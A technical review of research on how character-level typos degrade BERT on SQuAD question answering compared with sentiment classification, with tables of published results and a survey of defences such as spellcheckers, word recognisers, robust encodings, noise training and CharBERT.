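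One possible reason is that some texts are fragile to any change and the rest to none, but then Sun and colleagues should have found a larger loss too. Another is that something besides the typos lowered the scores on all the altered test sets. In that case, the last column of the table is a better guide than the total losses, because it compares altered sets with each other. By that measure, question answering (4.2 points) and sentiment classification (3.9) are about equally fragile.

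### One swap in three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing specific abilities of language models, in *Beyond Accuracy*. One of its tests swaps two neighbouring characters and counts how often the model's prediction changes. They ran this test on SQuAD, on sentiment classification, and on a task in which the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

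| Task | Text with the typo | BERT version | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | A tweet to an airline | Base | 5.2% |
| Duplicate questions | One of the two questions | Base | 18.2% |
| SQuAD | The question | Large | 11.6% |

In one SQuAD example, "duty" became "udty" in a question about the ideal duty of a Newcomen engine, and BERT's answer changed from "7 million" to "5 million".

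A swap changed BERT's prediction on SQuAD more than twice as often as in sentiment classification. This supports Sun and colleagues, although the gap is smaller than in their random-word test, where EM on SQuAD fell more than six times as much as accuracy on SST.

Several differences between the tests may hide part of the gap. The SQuAD model was the larger version of BERT, which may cope better with typos. The sentiment model was trained on film reviews but tested on tweets. Ribeiro and colleagues also counted a sentiment prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, so a positive prediction could change to neutral as well as to negative.

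Another rule, which counted a change as a failure only if the probability also moved by more than 0.1, could work in either direction. It left out sentiment predictions that were already close to a cut-off, but it may also have left out SQuAD answers that gained or lost a word. The test also counted changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a failure rate of 11.6% doesn't mean that BERT's score fell by 11.6 points.

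### Larger amounts of noise

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found that typos in randomly chosen words were enough to substantially lower BERT's scores in sentiment classification and sentence similarity. Two of these researchers extended the work to more tasks in *Noisy Text Data: Achilles' Heel of popular transformer based NLP models* (Bagla, Kumar and colleagues, 2021). They replaced between 5% and 25% of all characters with characters from neighbouring keys. Even the 5% rate is high, since it puts a typo in about 23% of five-letter words (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>).

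The table shows the scores of uncased BERT-base on a scale of 0 to 100. IMDB contains whole film reviews, while SST contains single sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Clean | 5% of characters | 10% | 25% | Relative loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.8 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 75.8 | 19% |
| SST (sentiment) | 91.8 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 19% |
| CoNLL-2003 (names) | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 20% |
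| SQuAD 2.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 | 55.2 | 33.0 | 54% |
| STS-B (similarity) | 89.6 | 77.9 | 62.4 | 35.5 | 60% |

Scores fell far more on question answering than on sentiment classification here. Bagla and colleagues tested 5,915 questions, almost the same as the number of answerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set (5,928), so they probably left out the unanswerable ones. If so, a system couldn't earn points by abstaining, which would explain how a score could be as low as 33 when a system that always abstains scores about 50 on the full set.

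Bagla and colleagues added the noise before splitting the data into training and test sets, so BERT also learned from misspelled text. The table therefore shows how well BERT can learn each task from noisy text, rather than how typos affect a model trained on clean text. Training on misspelled text probably makes the performance losses smaller, but it may help some tasks more than others.

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used more realistic errors in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*. They measured how often people make different kinds of mistakes in corrected essays and web discussions, then added errors to clean text at similar rates. Their tasks included sentiment classification and SQuAD 2.0, both with BERT-base, as well as translation and grammatical analysis. They found that sensitivity to errors "differs greatly" between tasks, and that the number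 of errors mattered far more than the mix of types.

One of the tasks was lemmatisation, which means finding each word's dictionary form. On text with errors typical of people learning Czech, the system made about 20 times as many mistakes as on clean text. It must spell the dictionary form exactly, even when the original word is misspelled. Náplava and colleagues point out that some other tasks need only an approximate understanding. Sentiment classification is probably one of these, since a model can often recognise a positive review without identifying every word.

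Their results also bear on whether losses grow in proportion to the number of errors, which the *NoiseQA* comparison of generated and human typos left open. Scores for grammatical analysis, name recognition and translation fell roughly in a straight line as the share of altered words rose to 30%. Bagla and colleagues' SQuAD scores also fell fairly steadily, by 6.5 to 9.8 points for each additional 5% of characters altered. This makes the proportional estimate for *NoiseQA* more plausible, although neither study took a model trained on clean text and tested it with several error rates in the question alone.

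### Two labels or thousands of spans

The most obvious difference between the tasks is the number of possible outputs. *RACE* (2017) notes that datasets like SQuAD are difficult because a passage usually contains so many possible answer spans. A typo could add to this difficulty, since any of thousands of spans could then score higher than the correct one, whereas in sentiment classification the typo has to push the prediction past the midpoint between two labels.

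But the number of outputs can't be the main cause. Detecting duplicate questions has only two possible outputs, yet BERT's predictions changed more often there than on SQuAD. Adding one output, "no answer", can also make question answering much more fragile. In tests by Yulong Wu and colleagues, the BERT model that could abstain had more than twice the relative loss on answerable questions as the one that couldn't. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020), which attacked models by changing the grammatical forms of words, also found models trained on SQuAD 2.0 more fragile than those trained on SQuAD 1.1. It suggests this is because the SQuAD 2.0 models have to judge whether a question has an answer as well as find the right span.

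The score of the highest-scoring wrong span probably matters more than the number of wrong spans. Most spans in a passage, such as "water vapor that", have almost no chance of being chosen as the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" The highest-scoring wrong span often overlaps with the right one, as "under gravity" does with "gravity".

Exact match (EM) treats a partly correct answer as completely wrong. Longer answers are more likely to incur this penalty. *FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French counterpart to SQuAD, shows that human EM scores fall quickly as answers get longer in both datasets, while human F1 scores fall much less. Sentiment classification has no similar penalty. If a typo lowers the probability of "positive" from 95% to 60%, a correct answer still gets full marks.

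The penalty explains much of the EM loss that Sun and colleagues found, but little of the loss from random typos in *NoiseQA*, where F1 fell as much as EM.

### Which words decide the answer

Another explanation is that a review contains many signs of its sentiment, while a question has only one or two words that show where the answer is. There is some evidence that classification in general can tolerate many damaged words. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 study in which typos in up to 40% of the words did less harm than expected to older classifiers that sorted news articles and online posts by topic. The researchers suggested that many of the damaged words carried little information and that the rest still held enough clues.

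For question answering, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, measured how few question words BERT needs. They repeatedly removed the least important word from each SQuAD question, stopping before BERT's answer changed. The average question shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3. In one example, "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" was reduced to "news", and BERT still correctly answered "Classic".

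For 40% of the questions, BERT found the same answer from the passage alone, with no question words left, so it didn't always need the one or two words that seem to locate the answer. In 85% of cases, BERT was also more confident after the words were removed. If a typo only hid one word, BERT should therefore be able to answer most questions.

The typos that Sun and colleagues found did much more harm than that. Even in the word with the smallest gradient, one typo made BERT lose almost half of its exact matches. A likely reason is that a typo replaces a word with unfamiliar pieces rather than just removing it, and an attacker can search for pieces that lead BERT to a different span.

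Sun and colleagues' results suggest that BERT's sentiment predictions depend heavily on a few words, while a typo almost anywhere in a question can change the answer. This also contradicts the idea that sentiment depends on more words than answers do. On SST, a typo in the word with the largest gradient did about 20 times as much damage as one in the word with the smallest gradient (23.9 points against 1.2). On SQuAD, the ratio was only about 1.5 for EM and 2 for F1. A typo in a random word of a review usually misses the important ones, which helps to explain why only 5.2% of sentiment predictions changed in the CheckList test.

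This dependence on a few words also makes sentiment classification vulnerable to typos. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023) reports robustness scores above 0.92 for BERT and two other models on SST under every kind of alteration except character changes.

The length of the text matters too. One typo affects a larger share of a question than of a review, so tests with a single typo exaggerate the fragility of question answering. Bagla and colleagues avoided this by changing the same share of characters in every text. When they changed 5% of the characters, BERT lost 2.4 points on the long IMDB reviews and 3.8 on the single sentences of SST. At 20%, it lost 12.8 on both. Longer texts therefore helped slightly, and only at the lower rate of noise. BERT still lost much more on SQuAD than on either, so length can't explain the whole difference.

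### Comparing two texts

In the CheckList test and in Bagla and colleagues' study, BERT lost most on detecting duplicate questions, rating similarity and answering questions. These tasks all require it to compare two texts, while sentiment classification and finding names require only one. A typo can break the match between a word in one text and the same word in the other. In Moradi and Samwald's results, however, BERT lost least on rating similarity, though the losses they report are hard to interpret for the reasons given above.

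In extractive question answering, a typo in the question can do less damage when the passage is intact, because the passage still contains the correct spelling and the answer. In sentiment classification, the misspelled review is the only input, so BERT has no clean copy of the text.

The passage may also explain why typos changed fewer predictions on SQuAD than in duplicate detection. A typo in a question weakens its match with the sentence that contains the answer, but often weakens its match with other sentences too, so the right span can still rank first. When BERT compares two Quora questions, it has no other candidates to rank. If the match becomes too weak, it predicts that they aren't duplicates. A weak match can likewise make a system trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstain. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether typos mostly change "duplicate" to "not duplicate" and rarely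 the reverse.

SQuAD 2.0 scores can overstate how much the passage helps a model. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports an F1 of 75.6 with full questions and 49.5 with no question, but much of the 49.5 came from unanswerable questions, for which abstaining is correct. With only the first half of each question, F1 fell to 36.4, perhaps because a partial question leads the model to attempt an answer when it should abstain.

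### Correcting for chance

A fair comparison also has to consider how far each score can fall. Guessing scores about 50 on SST but almost nothing on SQuAD 1.1, so a loss of 20 points is more serious in sentiment classification. One way to correct for this is to divide the loss by the model's lead over guessing:

$$\text{corrected loss} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{score with typos}}{\text{clean score} - \text{chance score}}$$

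On SST, for example, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 69.0 with one typo in the word with the largest gradient. Its lead over guessing fell from 42.9 to 19.0 points, a loss of 56%. Sun and colleagues didn't make this correction, so the percentages below are a new calculation from their scores. It uses a chance score of 50 for SST and 0 for SQuAD. (Using the scores for a random phrase, 1.1 EM and 4.1 F1, would raise the SQuAD percentages by at most about two points.)

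| Word that received the typo | SST, one typo | SST, up to two typos | SQuAD F1, one typo | SQuAD EM, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient | 56% | 71% | 48% | 71% |
| Random word | 16% | 29% | 31% | 56% |
| Smallest gradient | 3% | 6% | 23% | 48% |

With one typo in the most important word, sentiment classification lost a larger share of its performance than question answering lost in F1, but a smaller share than question answering lost in EM. Sun and colleagues also report an accuracy of 70.3 for this condition, which would make the SST loss 53%. With a typo in a random or unimportant word, question answering lost more in both F1 and EM.

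SST sentences are usually longer than SQuAD questions, so the column for two typos roughly shows the effect of length. Two typos in random words of a review did about as much damage as one in a question, measured by F1. Typos in unimportant words still did far more damage on SQuAD than on SST.

This correction suits random typos better than typos found by a search, which can push SST accuracy below 50%. If the lowest possible score is taken as 0% instead of 50%, the one-typo losses on SST are only 26%, 7% and 1%, and question answering is more fragile in every condition.

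Zero may also be the wrong baseline for SQuAD. Longpre and colleagues found that BERT gave the same answer in 40% of cases after the question was removed. If about 80% of those answers were right, BERT could match roughly 32% of the reference answers from the passage alone. Sun and colleagues' typos lowered BERT's EM to 23.6, which is below that figure. They used a different copy of BERT, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a well-chosen typo can reduce accuracy more than deleting the whole question.

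The same correction shrinks the gap in the tests with random typos. In the CheckList test, unreadable text would change about half of a two-label classifier's predictions, but could change nearly all the answers on SQuAD. The failure rates of 5.2% for the classifier and 11.6% on SQuAD are then about 10% and 12% of the possible maximum. The SQuAD figure rises to about 19% if 40% of BERT's answers would stay the same without the question. In Bagla and colleagues' study, the corrected losses are 9% on SST and just under 10% on SQuAD with 5% of characters altered, and 41% and 54% with 25% altered.

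Sun and colleagues' claim therefore holds for EM, where question answering lost the larger share in all three conditions. In F1, it holds for typos in random and unimportant words, but for typos in the most important word it depends on whether the right baseline for sentiment is 50% or zero. With random typos, question answering is probably somewhat more fragile, but the chance-corrected scores don't support "much more brittle".

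## Correcting the text and training on noise

Developers can make BERT more robust to typos without changing its architecture, either by correcting the text before it reaches BERT or by training BERT on misspelled text. These defences have mostly raised F1 by only a point or two on text with accidental typos, partly because such typos lower BERT's score by less than three points. Correction helps much more against adversarial typos, but it often lowers the score on clean text.

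### Using the passage as a dictionary

When Ravichander and colleagues had people retype questions, BERT's F1 fell by 2.82 points. Running an ordinary spellchecker on the retyped questions recovered 1.41 points, half of the loss.

They also tried a repair method that uses the passage instead of a dictionary:

1. Find the words in the question that don't appear in the passage.
2. For each one, find the passage word with the lowest character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits between the two words divided by the word's length.
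3. Replace the question word if this rate is within a threshold of 0.5.

In "What causes precipitatoin to fall?", the misspelled word isn't in the passage. The closest word in the passage is "precipitation", which differs in two of its 13 letters, a rate of 0.15, so the method restores the correct spelling.

The same rule can damage a correct question. Suppose the question is "What force causes precipitation to fall?" and the passage doesn't contain "force" but mentions the main "forms" of precipitation. Two of the five letters differ, a rate of 0.4, so the rule changes "force" to "forms". The question now points towards the passage's list of rain, snow and hail instead of gravity.

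Ravichander and colleagues limited wrong corrections by repairing only nouns and adjectives, or only names. Without this limit, the rule could also change "What" to "that", which is in the passage and differs by only one letter. However, the limit also leaves misspelled verbs such as "cuases" uncorrected.

Repairing nouns and adjectives raised F1 on the retyped questions from 81.84 to 82.60, and EM from 69.16 to 70.25, or 13 more exact matches out of 1,190 questions. Repairing names raised F1 to 82.22. Neither repair lowered the score on clean questions. On the generated typos, however, repairing nouns and adjectives left F1 almost unchanged, at 74.34 versus 74.43 without repair. Wrong replacements may have cancelled out some of the right ones. BERT's unrepaired F1 on these questions is 74.43 in the paper's appendix but 73.64 in its main results.

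The spellchecker gained more than the repair, and it can fix words that the passage doesn't contain. But the repair can use the passage to correct rare names that a spellchecker may not know. Because the repair needs the passage in advance, it suits questions about a known manual or policy better than questions that require a search.

### A word recogniser in front of BERT

Pruthi and colleagues designed a corrector to withstand adversarial typos. It is a small recurrent network that reads a sentence and predicts the correct form of each word. For a word with letters *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>l</sub>*, its input is

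$$x = \Big[\, e(c_1);\ \sum_{j=2}^{l-1} e(c_j);\ e(c_l) \,\Big]$$

where *e(c)* is a list of 66 numbers, one for each possible character, with a 1 for character *c* and 0 elsewhere. The input therefore records the first letter, the last letter, and how often each letter occurs in between, but not the order of the inner letters. "Precipitatoin" and "precipitation" give exactly the same input. A missing inner letter changes only one count.

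To train the network, Pruthi and colleagues misspelled the words of film reviews and had it predict the originals. This needs no sentiment labels, so the same recogniser can serve several tasks. It knows only 10,000 words and labels all others "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to handle these:

- Keep the word as it is, including any typo.
- Replace it with a neutral word, "a".
- Pass it to a second recogniser, trained on more reviews, which knows about 78,000 words.

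The tests ran each version with BERT on the SST film reviews and let an attacker change one or two letters inside the longer words. The word error rate is the share of words that a corrector gets wrong when most of the longer words are misspelled.

| Defence | Word error rate | Clean accuracy | One adversarial typo | Two adversarial typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random typos | – | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
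| Training on adversarial typos | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spellchecker (After the Deadline) | 11.2% | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words kept | 10.2% | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Using a second recogniser for unknown words gave the most accurate corrections, but replacing those words with "a" made BERT slightly more resistant to attacks. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling a word, divided by the number of typos tried. For models that read word pieces, sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser kept unknown words, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with "a". An attacker succeeds by trying many different inputs, so a corrector that turns most typos into the same few outputs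 leaves the attacker fewer to try.

This is clearest for swaps. With the neutral word, accuracy was 88.3 both on clean text and under the worst swap, because the recogniser treats a word and a version with two inner letters swapped as identical. But the attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word. The recogniser depends heavily on these letters, so it would probably do worse against typos such as "inspird", which Sun and colleagues' search could produce.

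Pruthi and colleagues tested the recogniser only on classification, although Ma and colleagues later ran it on SQuAD 2.0 as a comparison for CharBERT. On a classification task closer to question answering, deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, two adversarial typos lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0 to 31.0. The recogniser raised it to 81.5 when it kept unknown words and 82.5 when it replaced them with "a". But replacing them lowered accuracy on clean sentences to 84.0, because the recogniser also replaced correctly spelled names.

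### Why correction can lower the clean score

Names matter at least as much in question answering. If "Muqali" isn't in a recogniser's vocabulary, the question "Who was Muqali?" becomes "Who was a?" Correcting the passage is riskier, since the corrector might replace the answer. A system could avoid this by selecting the span in the corrected passage and copying the words at the same position in the original.

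New words cause similar errors. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives the example of "agentic", a recent term in AI that spellcheckers often flag. Some words also have more than one correct spelling, as Sperduti and Moreo point out with "labor" and "labour". If a corrector changes one to the other in the question but not in the passage, the two no longer match.

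Large language models can recognize more words and use more context, but they can change too much of the text they correct. *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about Rupert Murdoch's "remarried wife" in which the user had misspelled his name. A language model corrected the name but also changed "remarried wife" to "ex-wife", so the question was now about a different person.

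Qiu and colleagues reduced such errors in two ways. They gave the model related web page titles, earlier questions and Wikipedia entries, which helped it identify misspelled names. They also trained it with rewards for getting closer to the correct question and penalties for moving further away. On questions from a commercial system, the character error rate was 16.1% before correction and 15.4% after correction by the untrained model without extra information. Adding the retrieved text lowered the rate to 12.5%, and adding the training as well lowered it to 9.0%. They measured errors in the corrected questions and did not test whether the answers improved. About 90% of their test questions contained errors, so the results give little evidence about whether the model harms correct questions.

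*QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how correcting questions affects the answers. It tested two generative models that first search Wikipedia for passages, and averaged F1 over six sets of questions. Asking the models to correct each question before the search lowered F1 from 41.8 to 27.9 on clean questions, and from 38.0 to 26.9 when a fifth of the questions had errors. Correction therefore lowered F1 far more than the errors did. Zhang and colleagues blame overcorrection, and note that a model may start answering a question instead of correcting it.

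Their own method fine-tunes the models to correct questions using retrieved documents. Combined with a search component trained on misspelled questions, it raised F1 from 34.4 to 37.5 when 40% of the questions had errors. It did not lower F1 on clean questions, which was 42.3.

Some working systems use cautious correction. The assistant described in *chATLAS* (2026), which answers questions about the ATLAS experiment at CERN, uses a small language model to correct the spelling in each question. A more aggressive rewriting option is off by default.

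### Giving similar words the same code

A corrector has to predict which word the writer meant. Jones and colleagues avoid this step with robust encodings, which use a single code in place of words that typos can turn into one another. For example, "aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt". If both words have the same code, BERT receives the same input whichever one the writer meant.

To build the codes, Jones and colleagues took 100,000 common words and linked any two that share a possible typo. The allowed typos insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, without changing the first or last letter. The simplest version gives the same code to all words that are linked, whether directly or through other words. "At" and "about" share no typo, but both share one with "abet", so all three get the same code. The code is the most frequent word in the group, which allows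 BERT to use what it learned in pretraining but means that "aunt" may be replaced with "at".

A second version separates some of these words again. It balances two goals, stability and fidelity:

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|, \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_w \rVert^2$$

Here *ρ(w)* is the frequency of word *w*, and |*B(w)*| is the number of different codes its typos can map to. The vector *v<sub>w</sub>* represents the word, and *μ<sub>w</sub>* is the average of the vectors in its group, weighted by frequency. Stability is highest when all typos of a word map to one code. Fidelity is highest when every word has its own code, and it falls most when several frequent words share one. The method starts with each word in its own group and merges groups as long as this improves a weighted sum of stability and fidelity.

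This version gives "at" and "about" different codes because both are frequent. As a result, some typos of the rare word "abet" now get one code and some get another. A typo that could come from several words, such as "aet", gets the code of the most frequent one.

The codes also make it possible to guarantee a minimum accuracy. A sentence can have a huge number of misspelled versions, but these lead to only a few coded versions, often just one. Jones and colleagues can run BERT on every coded version and count the sentence as correct only if BERT is right each time. No attack limited to the allowed typos can push accuracy below the resulting figure, even with a typo in every word.

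They tested the method on six classification tasks. The closest to question answering is QNLI, which uses questions and sentences from SQuAD and requires the model to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. The accuracy figures under attack are guaranteed minimums for the two encodings. For the other systems, they come from a limited search, so a better attack could lower them.

| System | SST, clean | SST, attacked | QNLI, clean | QNLI, attacked |
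|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 8.7 | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Training on random typos | 92.2 | 17.1 | 87.4 | 10.7 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 89.6 | 53.2 | 80.5 | 32.3 |
| Encoding, all linked words together | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.3 | 70.5 |
| Encoding, balanced | 83.1 | 80.7 | 76.6 | 71.9 |

On QNLI, the balanced encoding raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to at least 71.9, but lowered accuracy on clean text by 12 points. That loss outweighs the benefit for a service whose users make only accidental typos, which do much less damage than an attack.

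A defence loses less accuracy on clean text if it covers fewer kinds of typo. Jones and colleagues also built an encoding for words with scrambled inner letters, which ignores the order of those letters, as the recogniser's input does. With this encoding, accuracy on QNLI was 83.4 both with and without an attack, about 5 points below BERT's score on clean text.

Nobody appears to have applied robust encodings to span extraction. It would require encoding both the question and the passage, so that matching words still match, and then copying the answer from the original passage. Rare names would be a problem, since a word that is neither in the list nor one typo away from a listed word becomes a blank. If a passage names two little-known generals, BERT might not be able to tell which one the question means.

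The guarantee would be practical for typos in the question, where a system could run every coded version and record the lowest EM or F1. Passages are harder because the number of versions multiplies with each ambiguous word. A passage with 20 ambiguous words, each with two possible codes, would have more than a million versions (2<sup>20</sup>).

### Training on misspelled questions

A model trained on noise needs no extra component when it answers questions. Ravichander and colleagues added noise to about 90,000 SQuAD training questions and trained BERT on the clean and noisy versions together. They tested keyboard typos, speech recognition errors, and machine translation errors, separately and all together. The table shows F1 scores.

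| Noise in training | Clean questions | Retyped questions | Generated typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.66 | 81.84 | 74.43 |
| Keyboard typos | 83.89 | 82.22 | 78.83 |
| Speech errors | 83.41 | 82.43 | 76.65 |
| Translation errors | 83.17 | 81.05 | 72.29 |
| All three | 80.64 | 78.55 | 77.63 |

(The paper's summary table lists 82.43 for retyped questions beside 83.89 for clean ones, but these scores belong to two different models.)

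Training BERT on generated keyboard typos recovered 4.4 points on typos from the same program, but only 0.4 points on retyped questions. The program makes only keyboard substitutions, which are rare among people's typos, so the training may have prepared BERT for the wrong errors. Sperduti and Moreo describe this as a general weakness of the method, since training data usually overrepresents some kinds of misspelling and can never cover them all.

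Surprisingly, training on speech errors helped most with retyped questions. The difference is only 0.2 points of F1 and six exact matches, so it could be due to chance. But a real effect is also plausible, because a model that copes well with missing words may also cope with words that a typo has made unrecognisable. In a separate test, the speech recogniser that supplied the training noise got 57% of words wrong, so BERT had to learn to answer from badly damaged questions. When Ravichander and colleagues removed all function words from the questions, the model trained on speech errors scored 76.1, compared with 67.8 for ordinary BERT.

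Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain typos. Only 51.6% of the retyped questions differed from the originals. If training on keyboard typos cost 0.77 points on the unchanged ones, as it did on the clean set, then its gain *g* on the misspelled ones follows from

$$0.516\,g - 0.484 \times 0.77 = 0.38, \qquad g \approx 1.5$$

A gain of 1.5 points on misspelled questions outweighs a loss of 0.77 on clean ones only if more than about a third of all questions contain typos. This estimate is rough because it is based on small differences in a set of 1,190 questions. Repairing nouns and adjectives raised the score more on retyped questions and did not lower it on clean ones.

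Newer studies of other tasks found no such drop in performance on clean text. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), adding noise to half of the training items of decision models raised accuracy on noisy text by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, without lowering it on clean text. The Portuguese gain recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, report gains of up to 19% under noise, also without a loss on clean text. Their study covers models that represent sentences as vectors and models that generate text, so neither result shows that span extraction would avoid this drop.

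Training on noise gave little protection against adversarial typos in tests by Pruthi and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues. It even made BERT more vulnerable to attacks with two typos. Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained models didn't generalise to typos in words they hadn't seen misspelled. One reason may be that typos can split a word into tokens in many ways. Tao and colleagues found that character noise changed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words at the same rate.

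Some methods train a model by slightly disturbing its internal vectors instead of misspelling the training text. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that this improved robustness to changed words, but that handling typos well also required adding character changes to the training text.

### Generating more questions

Extra training questions can help even without added typos. In *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021) used programs that pick possible answers from a paragraph and generate questions about them. They trained BERT-base first on the generated questions and then on 75,722 real ones from SQuAD. The table shows the model's F1 with each of four generators, including their own, VQAG, which they designed to produce varied questions.

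| Generator | Generated questions | Clean SQuAD questions | Retyped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.5 | 80.1 |
| HarQG | 1,205,000 | 83.3 | 80.3 |
| SemQG | 1,204,000 | 84.7 | 80.7 |
| VQAG | 432,000 | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| InfoHCVAE | 824,000 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

InfoHCVAE raised the score on retyped questions by 2.7 points, far more than training on typos did in *NoiseQA*, and also improved performance on clean questions. But the starting score was lower here, which left more room for improvement. VQAG raised both scores by 1.0 point, so its gain may reflect better question answering in general rather than better handling of typos. Only InfoHCVAE gained clearly more on the retyped questions than on the clean ones, but the two sets contain different questions.

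Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the generated questions helped because many were badly written, which exposed BERT to noise by accident. In their human evaluation, about a quarter of VQAG's questions were hard to understand. But they didn't evaluate InfoHCVAE's questions that way, and those helped more than VQAG's. They also warn that training on questions with wrong or missing answers could harm a system that has to recognise unanswerable questions, as in SQuAD 2.0.

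## Encoders that read characters

Correcting the text and training on noise both leave BERT's tokenizer in place, so an uncorrected typo still turns familiar pieces into unfamiliar ones. Some researchers have instead given the model letters, either alongside the pieces or alone. "Precipitatoin" still has 11 of its 13 letters in the right place, so a model that reads letters should have less to repair. In the test closest to misspelled SQuAD questions, a model that reads raw text lost about half as many points as a similar subword model on two of three tasks. But much of the robustness of character-reading models comes from training on misspelled words.

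### How CharBERT combines characters and pieces

Ma and colleagues built CharBERT, which adds a second channel to BERT. The first channel carries the usual WordPiece token vectors, and the second carries vectors made from characters.

The character channel starts with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. CharBERT uses a bidirectional GRU, which reads the characters of the whole input once from left to right and once from right to left. If *c<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup>* is character *j* of token *i*, and *W<sub>c</sub>* is a table of learned character vectors, then

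$$e_j^i = W_c\, c_j^i, \qquad h_j^i = \text{Bi-GRU}(e_j^i)$$

The character vector of a token with *n<sub>i</sub>* characters joins the outputs at its first and last characters:

$$h_i = [\,h_1^i;\ h_{n_i}^i\,]$$

WordPiece still sets the token boundaries, splitting "inspird" into ins, ##pi and ##rd as in BERT, but the GRU reads across them. Its right-to-left pass reaches the "i" of "ins" after reading the rest of the word, so the first piece's character vector can reflect all seven letters.

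Both channels pass through BERT's 12 layers and exchange information after each one. Let *t<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>i</sub>* be the token and character vectors at that point. The exchange first fuses them:

$$t_i' = W_1 t_i + b_1, \qquad h_i' = W_2 h_i + b_2, \qquad w_i = [\,t_i';\ h_i'\,]$$

$$m_{i,j} = \tanh\!\left(W_3^j \cdot w_{i:i+s_j-1} + b_3^j\right)$$

The second line is a convolution, in which filter *j* looks at *s<sub>j</sub>* neighbouring tokens at once. The outputs of all the filters form the fused vector *m<sub>i</sub>*. The exchange then splits this vector into one update for each channel and adds each update to the old vector:

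$$T_i = t_i + \text{GELU}(W_4 m_i + b_4), \qquad H_i = h_i + \text{GELU}(W_5 m_i + b_5)$$

GELU is a standard nonlinear function. The exchange adds to the old vectors instead of replacing them, so each channel keeps its own information. A normalisation step then keeps the values in a stable range.

Ma and colleagues started from BERT's existing weights and continued pretraining on English Wikipedia. The token channel predicts hidden tokens, as in BERT. For the character channel, a program drops, adds or swaps letters inside 15% of the words, and the model has to identify the original word from a list of 30,000. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the character vector *H<sub>i</sub>* after some further processing, and *u<sub>k</sub>* is the vector of word *k* in the list, the probability of word *k* is

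$$p(k \mid H_i) = \frac{e^{z_i \cdot u_k}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_i \cdot u_l}}$$

CharBERT predicts whole words because a typo can change the number of tokens in a word. It adds only about 5 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. To answer a question, it joins each token's two final vectors and scores the result as a possible start or end of the answer.

This also raised F1 on clean text, from 88.5 to 89.9 on SQuAD 1.1 and from 76.3 to 78.6 on SQuAD 2.0. When Ma and colleagues added the same channel to RoBERTa, F1 rose by 0.8 points on SQuAD 2.0 but fell by 0.6 on SQuAD 1.1.

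### How much answering ability survived

Ma and colleagues call their test adversarial, but its typos are random in the sense used here. For each word of four letters or more, a program drops, adds or swaps a character, or replaces one with a character from a nearby key, without using the model to choose the change. In SQuAD 2.0, they altered only the questions.

They report that this changed 22.97% of the words. That figure probably includes the words in the passages, which had no typos added, because the same rule changed 51.86% of the words in QNLI, where both the question and the sentence had typos added. If so, about half of the words in each SQuAD question had a typo, twice the rate of the generated typos in *NoiseQA*.

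The test included two other defences. AdvBERT (unrelated to the paper *Adv-BERT*) had the same extra pretraining as CharBERT but no character channel. The other defence put the word recogniser by Pruthi and colleagues in front of BERT. The table shows F1 on SQuAD 2.0 and each system's lead over the 50.07 points that a system gets by always abstaining.

| System | Clean | With typos | Lead, clean | Lead, with typos | Share of lead kept |
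|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.3 | 50.1 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 0% |
| AdvBERT | 76.6 | 52.4 | 26.5 | 2.3 | 9% |
| BERT with word recogniser | 63.5 | 55.2 | 13.4 | 5.1 | 38% |
| CharBERT | 78.6 | 56.3 | 28.5 | 6.2 | 22% |

CharBERT had the highest score with typos, but it beat a system that never answers by only 6.2 points, or about 740 of the 11,873 questions. On clean text, its lead was about 3,390 questions. The word recogniser kept a larger share of its lead over that system and scored only 1.1 points less than CharBERT with typos. But it lowered BERT's clean score by 12.8 points, so it is a poor choice unless most questions are badly misspelled.

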